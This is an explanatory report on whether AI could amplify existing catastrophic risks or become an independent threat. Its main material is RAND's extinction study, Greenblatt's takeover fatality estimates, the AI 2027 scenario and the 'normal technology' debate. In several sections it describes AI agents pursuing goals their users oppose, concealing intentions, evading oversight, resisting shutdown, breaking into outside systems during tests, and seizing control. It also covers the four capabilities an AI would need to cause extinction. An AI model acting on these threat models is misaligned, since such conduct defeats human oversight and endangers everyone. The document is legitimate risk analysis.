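An attacker can use AI to search software for flaws, write programs that exploit them and write deceptive messages tailored to particular victims. AI can also adjust an attack as defenders respond. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that sophisticated operations now require less skill.

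The evidence on cyberattacks comes from real incidents. The hacking campaign linked to the Chinese state and the break-ins by models under test in 2026 support the claims that AI lets more people carry out attacks and makes attacks more likely. The net effect remains uncertain because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

The argument that AI could make cyber attacks more severe relies on older events. NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, spread automatically far beyond its original target and caused over $10 billion in damage by one estimate. Attackers with AI could choose the most important parts of a power grid or financial system and disable them in the order that does the most harm. But 80,000 Hours thinks that even the most damaging cyber attack would come nowhere near causing extinction by itself.

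A cyber attack would more plausibly threaten humanity through another hazard. It might trigger a nuclear launch or give a violent group the information it needs to make a pathogen. The victims might also blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. In the earlier formula, these possibilities belong in the multipliers for war and plague.

### Nuclear and military decisions

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The Federation of American Scientists uses this incident to explain how AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous even if commanders never let AI launch weapons.

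An officer who receives a warning from an AI system may be unable to find out why the system produced it, and people tend to defer to machine warnings that look authoritative. AI also speeds up threat detection and the analysis of possible responses, so leaders may feel they have less time to check the warning or consult anyone before deciding. They can't take back a strike once they have ordered it, and the other side will respond to what it has seen.

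The danger also grows when AI connects different kinds of military operation. Suppose an AI system recommends a conventional strike on a communications centre that the enemy uses for both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may want only to win a local battle, but the enemy may conclude that the attacker is trying to disable its nuclear weapons, and may use them while it still can. Assurances that a person remains in control offer limited help, because outsiders cannot easily check them.

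Most of this argument is based on past crises. No experiment can measure how much AI changes the chance of nuclear war, and some of its effects could be good. AI could improve launch detection, which would reduce false alarms like Petrov's, and it might help countries verify agreements. 80,000 Hours is uncertain whether AI will substantially increase the risk of conflict in the short term.

How much risk AI adds by amplifying a danger depends on how large that danger already is. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* cites a 2019 estimate that the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia is 0.38% a year, with an 11% chance that such an exchange would cause a severe nuclear winter. If those figures stayed constant, the chance of a severe nuclear winter over thirty years would be about 1.2%. If AI doubled the yearly chance of an exchange,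 the thirty-year chance of a severe nuclear winter would be about 2.5%.

The argument that AI amplifies nuclear danger is almost entirely that it could make nuclear war more likely. AI does not give many more people access to nuclear weapons, because an advanced weapon requires materials and facilities that advice can't replace, though AI might help a terrorist plan an attack with radioactive material. AI also does not make warheads more destructive, but faster decisions could make a war harder to stop and therefore more severe.

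### Catastrophe without goals

AI could amplify familiar dangers to an existential scale even if no AI system had goals of its own. This is one objection to finding the amplifier argument reassuring because humanity has survived those dangers so far. Carlsmith's argument for an independent threat requires AI systems that make plans and understand what they could gain from power, but when AI acts as an amplifier, a human could do the planning and have that understanding.

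An intelligence agency could permanently disempower everyone else using an AI system that is superb at hacking, persuasion and analysis but does nothing until someone gives it a task. The agency's officers would decide when to act, whom to deceive and when to hide. They would use the system to infiltrate other governments and to make banks, armies and hospitals depend on services that only the agency can provide, until nobody could remove them. All this could happen without the AI wanting anything. It could also happen sooner than a takeover by AI because it requires less advanced technology.

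Defenders of the amplifier view can reply that human plotters are easier to catch. Plotters have to communicate, move money and give orders, and police and spies have long experience of detecting such activity. They can also direct only a limited number of systems at once, and any member of the group may lose their nerve or betray the others. This reply is good while a plot needs thousands of people, but it weakens if AI can do most of their work.

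Some catastrophes might also happen without anyone planning them. In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory*, which holds that serious accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another so quickly that operators cannot contain a failure. The Federation of American Scientists fears that AI is making armies, markets and infrastructure more like this as they come to depend on connected automated systems. Several small failures could then combine into a disaster.

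Other researchers studied organisations that run hazardous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They concluded that constant monitoring, practice and a willingness to stop work when something looks wrong can keep even complicated systems safe. But those organisations control their own equipment and staff, whereas AI systems often span companies and countries, and their developers are under pressure to move quickly.

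Another weakness of the second premise is that AI might help people invent hazards that do not exist yet. Scientists first theorised about nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. In 2020 Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30 over roughly a century. Nobody can check this figure, but anyone who expects AI to compress decades of science into a few years has reason to expect some of these dangers sooner.

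### When an amplifier acts by itself

Another objection concerns the first premise. Companies increasingly give AI agents a broad objective and let them choose the steps. The more of those steps an agent chooses, the less a person directs it. If an agent pursued an objective that its users opposed, AI would be a threat itself, rather than only making human threats worse.

The Federation of American Scientists compares an AI agent with the wrong goals to a disloyal employee, who is dangerous because colleagues have already shared the passwords. The agent may have acquired those goals in training, and tests may have failed to reveal them. It still receives tools, data and permissions because it would be of little use without them. Weak supervision can then allow the agent itself to become an attacker, as well as let outside attackers in.

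An AI system that escaped control and copied itself across many networks would undermine the usual defences against familiar dangers. Deterrence works on governments because they have something to lose and can make credible promises, but nobody knows how to threaten or reassure such a system.

Critics reply that today's agents still work on tasks people gave them. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were trying to complete an exercise, and their developers could stop them. Critics also point out that many laboratory demonstrations of AI resisting shutdown or manipulating tests rely on artificial situations or on instructions that encourage such behaviour. These demonstrations do not establish that a model would misbehave unprompted in ordinary use.

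These replies are reasonable for present systems, but they support the first premise only as long as people can correct the agents they use. An agent that oversteps its instructions but stops when someone objects is a faulty tool, while one that looks for a way around the objection meets this report's test for an independent threat. People who expect AI to spread slowly through institutions, as in the "AI as normal technology" view, think there will be plenty of time to make sure agents stay correctable. Those who expect rapid progress think the first premise could become false within a few years.

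Both positions can be right at different times, because AI could mainly amplify other dangers in 2026 and become an independent threat by 2040.

### An estimate that separates cause from recoverability

Hardly anyone has tried to quantify how the risk divides. One attempt is *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a May 2023 forum post entered in an Open Philanthropy contest. All its figures assume that by 2070 people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every economically valuable mental task as well as a human professional.

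| Outcome, if people develop AGI by 2070 | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| All AI catastrophes | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |
| Share that is unrecoverable | 63% | 36% | 45% |

Some totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding, and the last row comes from dividing the first by the third.

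The writers started with forecasts from users of the website Metaculus, who gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if that happened. Multiplying the two gives about 17%. The writers then divided this by 65%, the chance of AGI by 2070 that they took from a model by Ajeya Cotra, and got 26%.

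To divide up the 26%, they imagined sixteen kinds of world, which differed in whether competition was intense or mild, whether AI advanced quickly or slowly, whether one system or several came to dominate, and whether the AI was aligned. They assigned each kind a probability, then judged how often a catastrophe in that world would come from loss of control and how often humanity would be unable to recover. They counted a lasting dystopia as unrecoverable if humanity had less than a 50% chance of returning to its earlier level within a thousand years.

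Taken at face value, the results imply that other causes are nearly twice as likely as loss of control to produce a catastrophe, but that a catastrophe from loss of control is nearly twice as likely to be permanent. These differences almost cancel out, so the figures for unrecoverable catastrophe are close, at 5.7% and 6.0%. One expert could therefore call misuse the more likely disaster and another could call loss of control the graver one without contradicting each other.

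The exact figures deserve little trust. The writers used single guesses instead of ranges, and they admitted afterwards that they should have consulted at least a few researchers. They were also reassured that Metaculus implied a similar total for existential catastrophe, about 12%. That comparison is flawed because only their figure assumes AGI by 2070. Dividing the Metaculus figure by 65%, as they did with the first figure, gives about 18%.

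Their categories also do not match the two positions exactly. They counted an automated military system that escalates a war by mistake as loss of control, whereas the earlier classification treats it as amplification. Their other causes include plague and nuclear war, but also permanent dictatorship and the slow erosion of human values. The 5.7% is therefore only a rough guide to the size of an independent threat.

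Changing the overall 26% would change every figure in the same proportion, so it matters less for the comparison than how often humanity recovers. A commenter on the post challenged the writers on this point, arguing that early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and rapid vaccine production would work against a pandemic made with AI much as they do against a natural one. The writers replied that they were unsure how AI might create highly novel strains but thought the risk was not trivial. Their post had already argued that attackers have the advantage over defenders. If the commenter is right, and only 18% of catastrophes from other causes are unrecoverable, the existential risk from those causes falls from 6.0% to about 3.0%. Loss of control would then account for almost two thirds of the total existential risk, even though other causes would still produce most of the catastrophes.

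## Whether a catastrophe could go as far as extinction

A catastrophe can be unrecoverable without killing everyone. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a research review, cites a definition under which a global catastrophe is one that kills at least 10 million people. Ten million deaths would leave more than 99.8% of humanity alive. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill almost everyone, across many different environments, and leave the few survivors unable to stay alive or have children.

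A person can therefore expect AI to kill hundreds of millions of people and still think extinction very unlikely, because she doubts that the catastrophe would kill everyone. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters lowered their probabilities by similar amounts when going from catastrophe to extinction, so this doubt explains little of the gap between the two groups. But whether a catastrophe would kill everyone is the main point in dispute for some well-known sceptics.

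### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics who hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anybody survived.

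The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate, and came closest to ruling out nuclear war as a cause of extinction. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if AI launched them all.

Engineered disease looked more plausible as a cause of extinction. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and AI would have to reach them too. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. AI would have to arrange for these gases to be produced without alerting international monitors.

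Vermeer says all of these scenarios would be immensely challenging to carry out and none could happen by accident. He also says it is "not absurd" to think AI could one day kill everyone. The sceptical team had looked for reasons why extinction was impossible, but showed only that it would be hard to bring about.

One of those reasons is that even a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

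| Share of people killed | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | 100,000 |
| 99% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 1 |

Even the last row falls short of extinction, which the 2022 tournament defined as a population below 5,000. The later deaths would also be harder to cause than the earlier ones, because whatever killed everyone else might never harm the survivors. They would disproportionately be people on remote islands, people with natural resistance and people who had isolated themselves in time.

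The number of survivors can also be falsely reassuring. A hundred people scattered through a depopulated city, with no electricity and no harvest coming, may be worse off than fifty on a farm. The arithmetic is good evidence that a single catastrophe would leave people alive, but much weaker evidence about whether they would recover.

*AI 2027* appears to account for survivors. In the passage that Pinker quotes, a few people survive the first attack in bunkers and submarines, and drones then hunt them down. Survivors of an ordinary war or plague do not face this kind of pursuit.

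RAND's team concluded that AI would need four capabilities to finish the job:

- It would need the aim of causing extinction.
- It would need control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help it, and conceal what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep going without human support, because much of the work would remain after society began to collapse.

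The team expected the attempt to fail if the AI lacked any one of these. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

These conditions matter for the choice between the two positions. If AI makes a nuclear false alarm more likely, or helps a terrorist make a known virus, a huge number of people could die, but nothing would then seek out and kill the survivors. People who see AI as an amplifier therefore have a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe. However, the aim of causing extinction could come from a person instead of the AI. The Sociable, a technology news site that covered the study, mentions that someone could program AI to cause devastation. This would be misuse, and the AI might carry on after that person was dead.

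Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits highly and the danger is so uncertain. He instead favors reducing nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful heat-trapping chemicals, improving pandemic surveillance and researching AI safety. The first three would do little about an AI that gained power by other means.

### Control before killing

In the main reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory calculated that only about 0.01% of the population had to die before the rest lost control. An AI that had won control could then cause extinction by any means and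 over any length of time, for example by ordering some people to kill others or by having a small group make weapons under a false pretext.

At the Dutch ratio, about a million deaths would be enough to subdue the eight billion people now alive. That is far below the 10% of the population that many writers say must die for an event to count as a global catastrophe. If the Observatory is right, humanity could permanently lose control without a global catastrophe first, and RAND's count of survivors would then be irrelevant.

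But the ratio leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting and, more importantly, the role of the German army. The Dutch surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam because more bombers could follow and German troops were already in the country. The 0.01% shows how little killing a conqueror has to do once it has overwhelming force, but not how an AI would get that force. The Netherlands also became free again in 1945, because other countries had fought on. To make its control permanent, an AI would have to defeat or outwit every power that could come to the rescue.

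The Observatory suggests that an AI might not need an army. It might manipulate news and social media until people no longer wanted to resist, or rob banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people with the proceeds. The Observatory also questions why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three hazards that RAND chose. That is a fair criticism of any claim to have covered every route, but the possibility of an unknown fourth route is no reason to prefer one probability estimate to another. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

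One commenter on the reply complained that it unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only methods capable of causing extinction. The complaint has some merit, because the Observatory shows only that an AI might not need to rely on the three hazards at the start, not that RAND misjudged any of them. The dispute then becomes whether AI could take control, the last premise of the argument for an independent threat. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to do much better first: plan by itself over long periods, hide its actions, evade oversight, get access to real-world systems and resist attempts to shut it down.

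The reply also doesn't explain why an AI would want, or at least accept, the death of everybody, which any argument from loss of control to extinction has to do. After the Dutch surrender, the occupiers murdered more than 100,000 Jewish inhabitants, nearly ninety times as many people as the bombing had killed. Control made mass murder much easier, as the Observatory's argument implies. Yet the occupiers left most of the population alive, because they had no plan to exterminate it and wanted its labour.

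People also surrender because they expect to live. If they knew that an AI meant to kill them, they would have nothing to lose by fighting, so the AI would have to hide its intention until they could no longer resist. Concealment is one of RAND's four requirements, and an AI that took control first would still have to meet it.

### Marcus's challenge and the best answer to it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, would doubt that AI could cause human extinction even if it had a motive to. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that neither Cooper nor his viewers needed to worry about that.

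Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over, now or soon, though he presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually. Even if a superintelligence wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, he argues, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction do this with any sophistication. He considers the book by Yudkowsky and Soares the best attempt, but finds its account of the killing weak and unconvincing. In his view, these writers imagine the greatest war in history while knowing nothing about how war works, and they underestimate people.

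Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, agrees that most AI insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields from which they expect extinction to come. This criticism is hard to dispute when applied to engineers who quote odds. But a team at RAND, which has worked on nuclear strategy since the Cold War, started with Marcus's doubts and still could not rule out extinction.

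Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, always assumed that machines could surpass the best humans. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), he complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how an AI comes to have the wrong goals, but only two or three vague paragraphs on how it wipes out humanity.

People who predict extinction often compare a contest with AI to a game of chess against a much stronger player, where you can be sure you will lose without knowing which moves will beat you. Kaveh replies that the comparison fails in the physical world, where materials take a long time to move, many events are unpredictable, and preparations for a simultaneous worldwide attack would be very hard to hide.

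His point about materials weakens fast scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which the AI builds around humans for only about three months before it finds them too much in the way. It is a weaker objection to a scenario in which people spend twenty years building the factories themselves and handing over control of them.

The best answer from the concerned side is that extinction could be a by-product of industrial growth rather than of the war Marcus describes. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, considers what would happen after AI systems with the wrong goals took effectively all power. He argues that if nothing then motivated them to keep people alive, people would probably die as the systems expanded industry. They might boil the oceans, or take apart the living world for energy and materials. If Greenblatt is right, RAND's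 first requirement is too strict, because AI systems could cause extinction while pursuing a different aim.

Everyone could die this way, but Greenblatt thinks they probably would not. Keeping people alive would probably slow such a civilisation's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so a very slight wish to spare humanity might be enough. That wish might survive from training, or other beings who cared about humans might offer the AI systems something in exchange for keeping humans alive.

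Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive at about 85%. He sees about a 20% chance that this motive would not be enough, perhaps because rival AI systems were racing or because the AI never acted on it. Together, these figures give a 68% chance that the motive exists and is enough, which he rounds to 70%. After some adjustments, including one for the chance of a much stronger motive, he estimates that industrial growth would cause extinction in about 15% of takeovers. He adds about 4 percentage points for AI that actively wants people dead and about 5 for killing during the takeover itself, for a total of around 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average a takeover would kill about half of humanity.

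Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the result is highly sensitive to his 85% chance that AI would care at least a little. A commenter who accepted the outline of the argument put that chance at no more than 10–15%. If indifferent AI with all the power would leave nobody alive, as Greenblatt assumes, the commenter's figure raises the chance of extinction after a takeover from 25% to at least 85%.

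In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects that people would fight back as the factories spread, unless they lost all their power almost instantly. He therefore expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between. Human resistance would mean something like the war Marcus discusses, which again raises his question of how the machines would win it.

Greenblatt partly answers Marcus's challenge. He describes how everyone could die without hatred or a world war, but he assumes the AI victory that Marcus wants someone to explain. His case for extinction then depends on a guess about whether the victorious AIs would be slightly kind, and no one can check that guess against experience.

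### Dependence on human labour

AI depends on people for far more than electricity. Its data centres need spare parts, and making and shipping those parts takes mines, refineries, chip factories and ports, all of which employ people. RAND therefore made survival without human support one of its four requirements.

While an AI depends on human labour, that dependence protects the workers it needs much more than everyone else. If an AI needed 50 million people to keep its machines running, the other 99.4% of humanity could die without harming the AI. Humanity would not be extinct, but the survivors might live under compulsion with no prospect of freedom.

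It also weakens as robots improve. According to the Observatory, RAND's authors thought an attack with a new pathogen would require widespread, generally capable robots. The Observatory replied that such robots may not be far off, and that an AI could hire or persuade people to help anyway. A commenter thought drones might already be good enough.

Robots that could help with an attack would still fall far short of replacing humanity afterwards. The attack might need machines that work for a few days, but replacing people would take machines that can mine, refine, build and repair for years, and make more of themselves as they wear out. A robot workforce able to do 99% of these jobs could still stop if the remaining 1% included repairing the power grid. The AI would therefore depend on people for longer than the number of robots would suggest, although it could store spares or keep a few human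 technicians while it worked on automating the remaining jobs.

Progress in robotics also undermines part of Kaveh's argument about logistics. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), RAND warned that millions of robots may be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If so, the AI would not have to build a workforce in secret and ship it around the world, because the robots would already be in warehouses and homes. RAND expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks that properly applying existing good practice for securing such machines could reduce the danger.

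RAND has also run an exercise in which AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power. Seizing a city's waterworks would give an AI leverage over the people who live there. But an AI might be able to do that long before it could keep the pumps working for ten years with nobody left in the city. Until then, it could be strong enough to rule people but still depend on them too much to kill them all.

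### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

Freitas-Groff (2023) found a similar contrast using a different method in *AI Reference Classes*. Before considering any detailed argument, he made starting estimates from sets of past events that might resemble a takeover or an extinction caused by AI. He estimated that AI control of the world was far more likely than human extinction, and placed existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, somewhere between the two. He acknowledges that the exercise was rough, and someone who picked different events could get different numbers.

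Two people can give similar estimates of extinction risk even if they disagree about how likely an AI takeover is and how likely it would be to cause extinction. Suppose one puts the chance of a takeover at 10% and the chance that a takeover leads to extinction at 25%, while the other puts them at 3% and 90%. Their estimates of extinction are almost equal, at 2.5% and 2.7%. But if every takeover would permanently disempower humanity, the first person's estimate of existential catastrophe from takeover is 10% and the second's is 3%. A survey question that combines extinction with disempowerment, as AI Impacts' does, would show that gap but not their disagreement about whether anyone would survive.

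Forecasts of extinction also depend on the period they cover. Greenblatt counts an extinction if a takeover causes it within 300 years. Someone who expected AI to seize power in 2060 and the last human to die in 2200 could truthfully forecast no extinction by 2100. Greenblatt also defines "death" more broadly than most people do, including cases in which an AI alters a person's mind without consent so much that they become someone very different. His 25% estimate therefore includes some outcomes in which people remain physically alive.

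Even if Marcus is right that nobody will annihilate the species, AI could still take control permanently. His fears include a dangerous concentration of power in the AI companies. RAND's findings are also compatible with humanity's permanent disempowerment, because the team studied only human extinction.

Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of ending in extinction, since humanity would lose control of its future in both cases. This argument is persuasive for someone who cares mostly about what humanity could become over thousands of years, but the difference would matter a great deal to a parent who mainly wants her children to live.

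## How fast AI will change the world

Whether AI systems could take control depends partly on how fast their abilities grow compared with how fast people can respond. If growth is slow, people can find faults, repair defences and write rules between generations of systems, and AI will probably remain a tool that makes other dangers worse. If growth is fast, people may lose control of the systems before understanding them.

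Suppose a government needs three years to notice a danger and act on it. If AI's capability doubles every three years, the new rules will take effect when systems are twice as capable as the ones that prompted them. If capability doubles every six months, the systems will be 64 times as capable. Capability has no natural unit, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly a fixed delay becomes a problem.

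Forecasts about AI often run together three speeds:

- *Improvement*: how quickly AI systems become more capable.
- *Adoption*: how quickly people and organisations put those capabilities to regular use.
- *Response*: how quickly governments, companies and the public set up rules and defences.

A hospital may wait years for permission to use software that already works, so slow adoption is not evidence that AI systems are weak. Even if AI improves quickly, the response to a dangerous model may still succeed, because engineers can sometimes disconnect it within hours.

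### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because a new capability changes little until people have built products with it, learned to use them and reorganised their work around them. Factory owners, for example, needed about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, since they first had to redesign their factories.

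In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process by which AI changes the world into four stages. Invention produces a method, such as the language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. In early adoption, individuals use the product to make simple apps. Adaptation comes last and can require changes to organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so speeding up the first stages does little to speed up the last.

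Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, later published a guide to common misreadings of the essay, such as confusing deployment with adoption. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT added models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

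Their reasons for expecting people to stay in control are separate from these economic ones. They think people can control AI without first solving alignment or making a scientific breakthrough. An organisation can restrict a system's access, monitor what it does and install fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong, as engineers do with other machines. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. They also want *resilience*, which means spreading defences through society so that no single failure is fatal.

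Slow adoption of AI protects people from only some dangers. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can use AI without waiting for organisations to change their habits. Their case against alarm about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than it helps attackers, and on whether governments invest in defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

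The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies. This is a fair objection to any argument based only on the pace of change, because a technology could spread as slowly as electricity and still eventually make decisions that nobody could reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that people use the slow spread to build controls, but this covers only the period they discuss, and they decline to forecast what comes after it.

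### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which adoption by the wider economy hardly matters, because the most important user of AI is the company that makes it. This fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI agents to find better ways of building AI. They measure the agents' effect on *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same computing power.

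1. In early 2026, agents that write code make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without them.
2. The faster research produces a better agent, which by January 2027 triples the rate of progress.
3. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an agent that codes better than any human. Progress is only four times as fast as without AI, because people still have to choose good experiments and the company has a limited number of chips to run them on.
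4. By September 2027 a new agent is better than any human at AI research as a whole. Progress becomes about fifty times as fast, so that OpenBrain makes a year's advances every week.
5. Superintelligence follows within months.

Human overseers fall behind around the fourth step and have to rely on weaker AI systems to check the strongest one. While the company is racing a Chinese rival, they find signs that the strongest system is working against them. In one of the two endings, they continue anyway and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control.

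The speed-up jumps from fourfold to fiftyfold between the third and fourth steps. To see why such a jump is possible, suppose AI does part of the research thirty times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their usual pace.

| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 7.7 times |
| 99% | 23 times |
| 100% | 30 times |

While people still do half the work, even an infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. Most of the gain comes when the last human tasks are automated. A company could therefore automate much of its research with modest results, and then see progress accelerate sharply within a short time. But this acceleration won't happen if the last 10% of the work includes something AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a long training run to finish.

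In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers a subtler reason why AI might not rapidly speed up its own progress. Some new methods help very little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Some of the progress credited to better research may therefore come from having more chips. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would discover less than past trends suggest. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for a feedback loop, but he thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and their computing power doesn't grow much in that time. Only the companies have the data to check this guess.

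Narayanan and Kapoor reject the self-improvement loop for another reason. They think the obstacles to building and deploying very powerful AI lie mostly outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

The *AI 2027* team has since moved its dates later. According to AXRP's 2026 interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the story's timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, all three forecasters below had medians later than the story's dates.

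| Median year for "strong AGI" | In April 2025 | In November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

*Strong AGI* here means AI that can do almost everything the best humans can do on a computer, just as well but faster and cheaper. The revisions of two to four years came from new events and a better model of the timing. They do not affect the feedback loop, which could run just as quickly if it started in 2033.

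### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025, supporters of both views spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the near future and, to their surprise, did not find one. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a statement of what they agreed on, and both writing teams revised it until they could all sign it. Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published the result that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

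The two sides agree on eleven points, and the first two best explain the dispute. The first is that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates one part of research, other parts will become bottlenecks, so progress will speed up, but not dramatically. The second is that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would then consider their own framework to have failed.

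They expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years, but none would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would not be discovering new science independently in early 2029. The Navier–Stokes proof already makes this forecast look too cautious, at least for mathematics.

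The two sides agree on more about safety than their public quarrel suggests. They write that nobody has solved alignment and that tests often miss the faults that remain, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They agree that AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also agree that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and admit independent auditors, and that governments should watch for any company that tries to automate its research in secret.

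What they still dispute comes down to a few connected claims:

- *Where strong AGI comes from*. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience of the real world, which would limit its pace. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think companies could get there mainly by automating research.
- *How much tests reveal*. Both sides see a gap between a high score and useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is so wide that people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years.
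- *Whether control is enough*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think controls work on weaker systems but will fail as AI becomes superhuman, so strong AGI has to be aligned.

The third claim bears most directly on whether AI could be an independent threat. If controls keep working on superhuman systems, a fast feedback loop would be disruptive but survivable. If they stop working, slow progress would only postpone the danger, unless researchers used the time to solve alignment. Other forecasters disagree about timing far more than these two groups do. Their median dates for AI displacing humans are as far apart as 2045 and 2450.

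### How fast AI is improving

The loop in *AI 2027* begins with agents that help with research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November, estimates how often the company's own agents finished researchers' tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, but in only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users.

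These figures show fast improvement, with a doubling in seven months, but they don't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and someone still has to decide what to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that planning accounted for a minimal share of what agents wrote, and that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become a bottleneck, as in the table above, and names computing power as another. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman AI researcher exists by September 2027.

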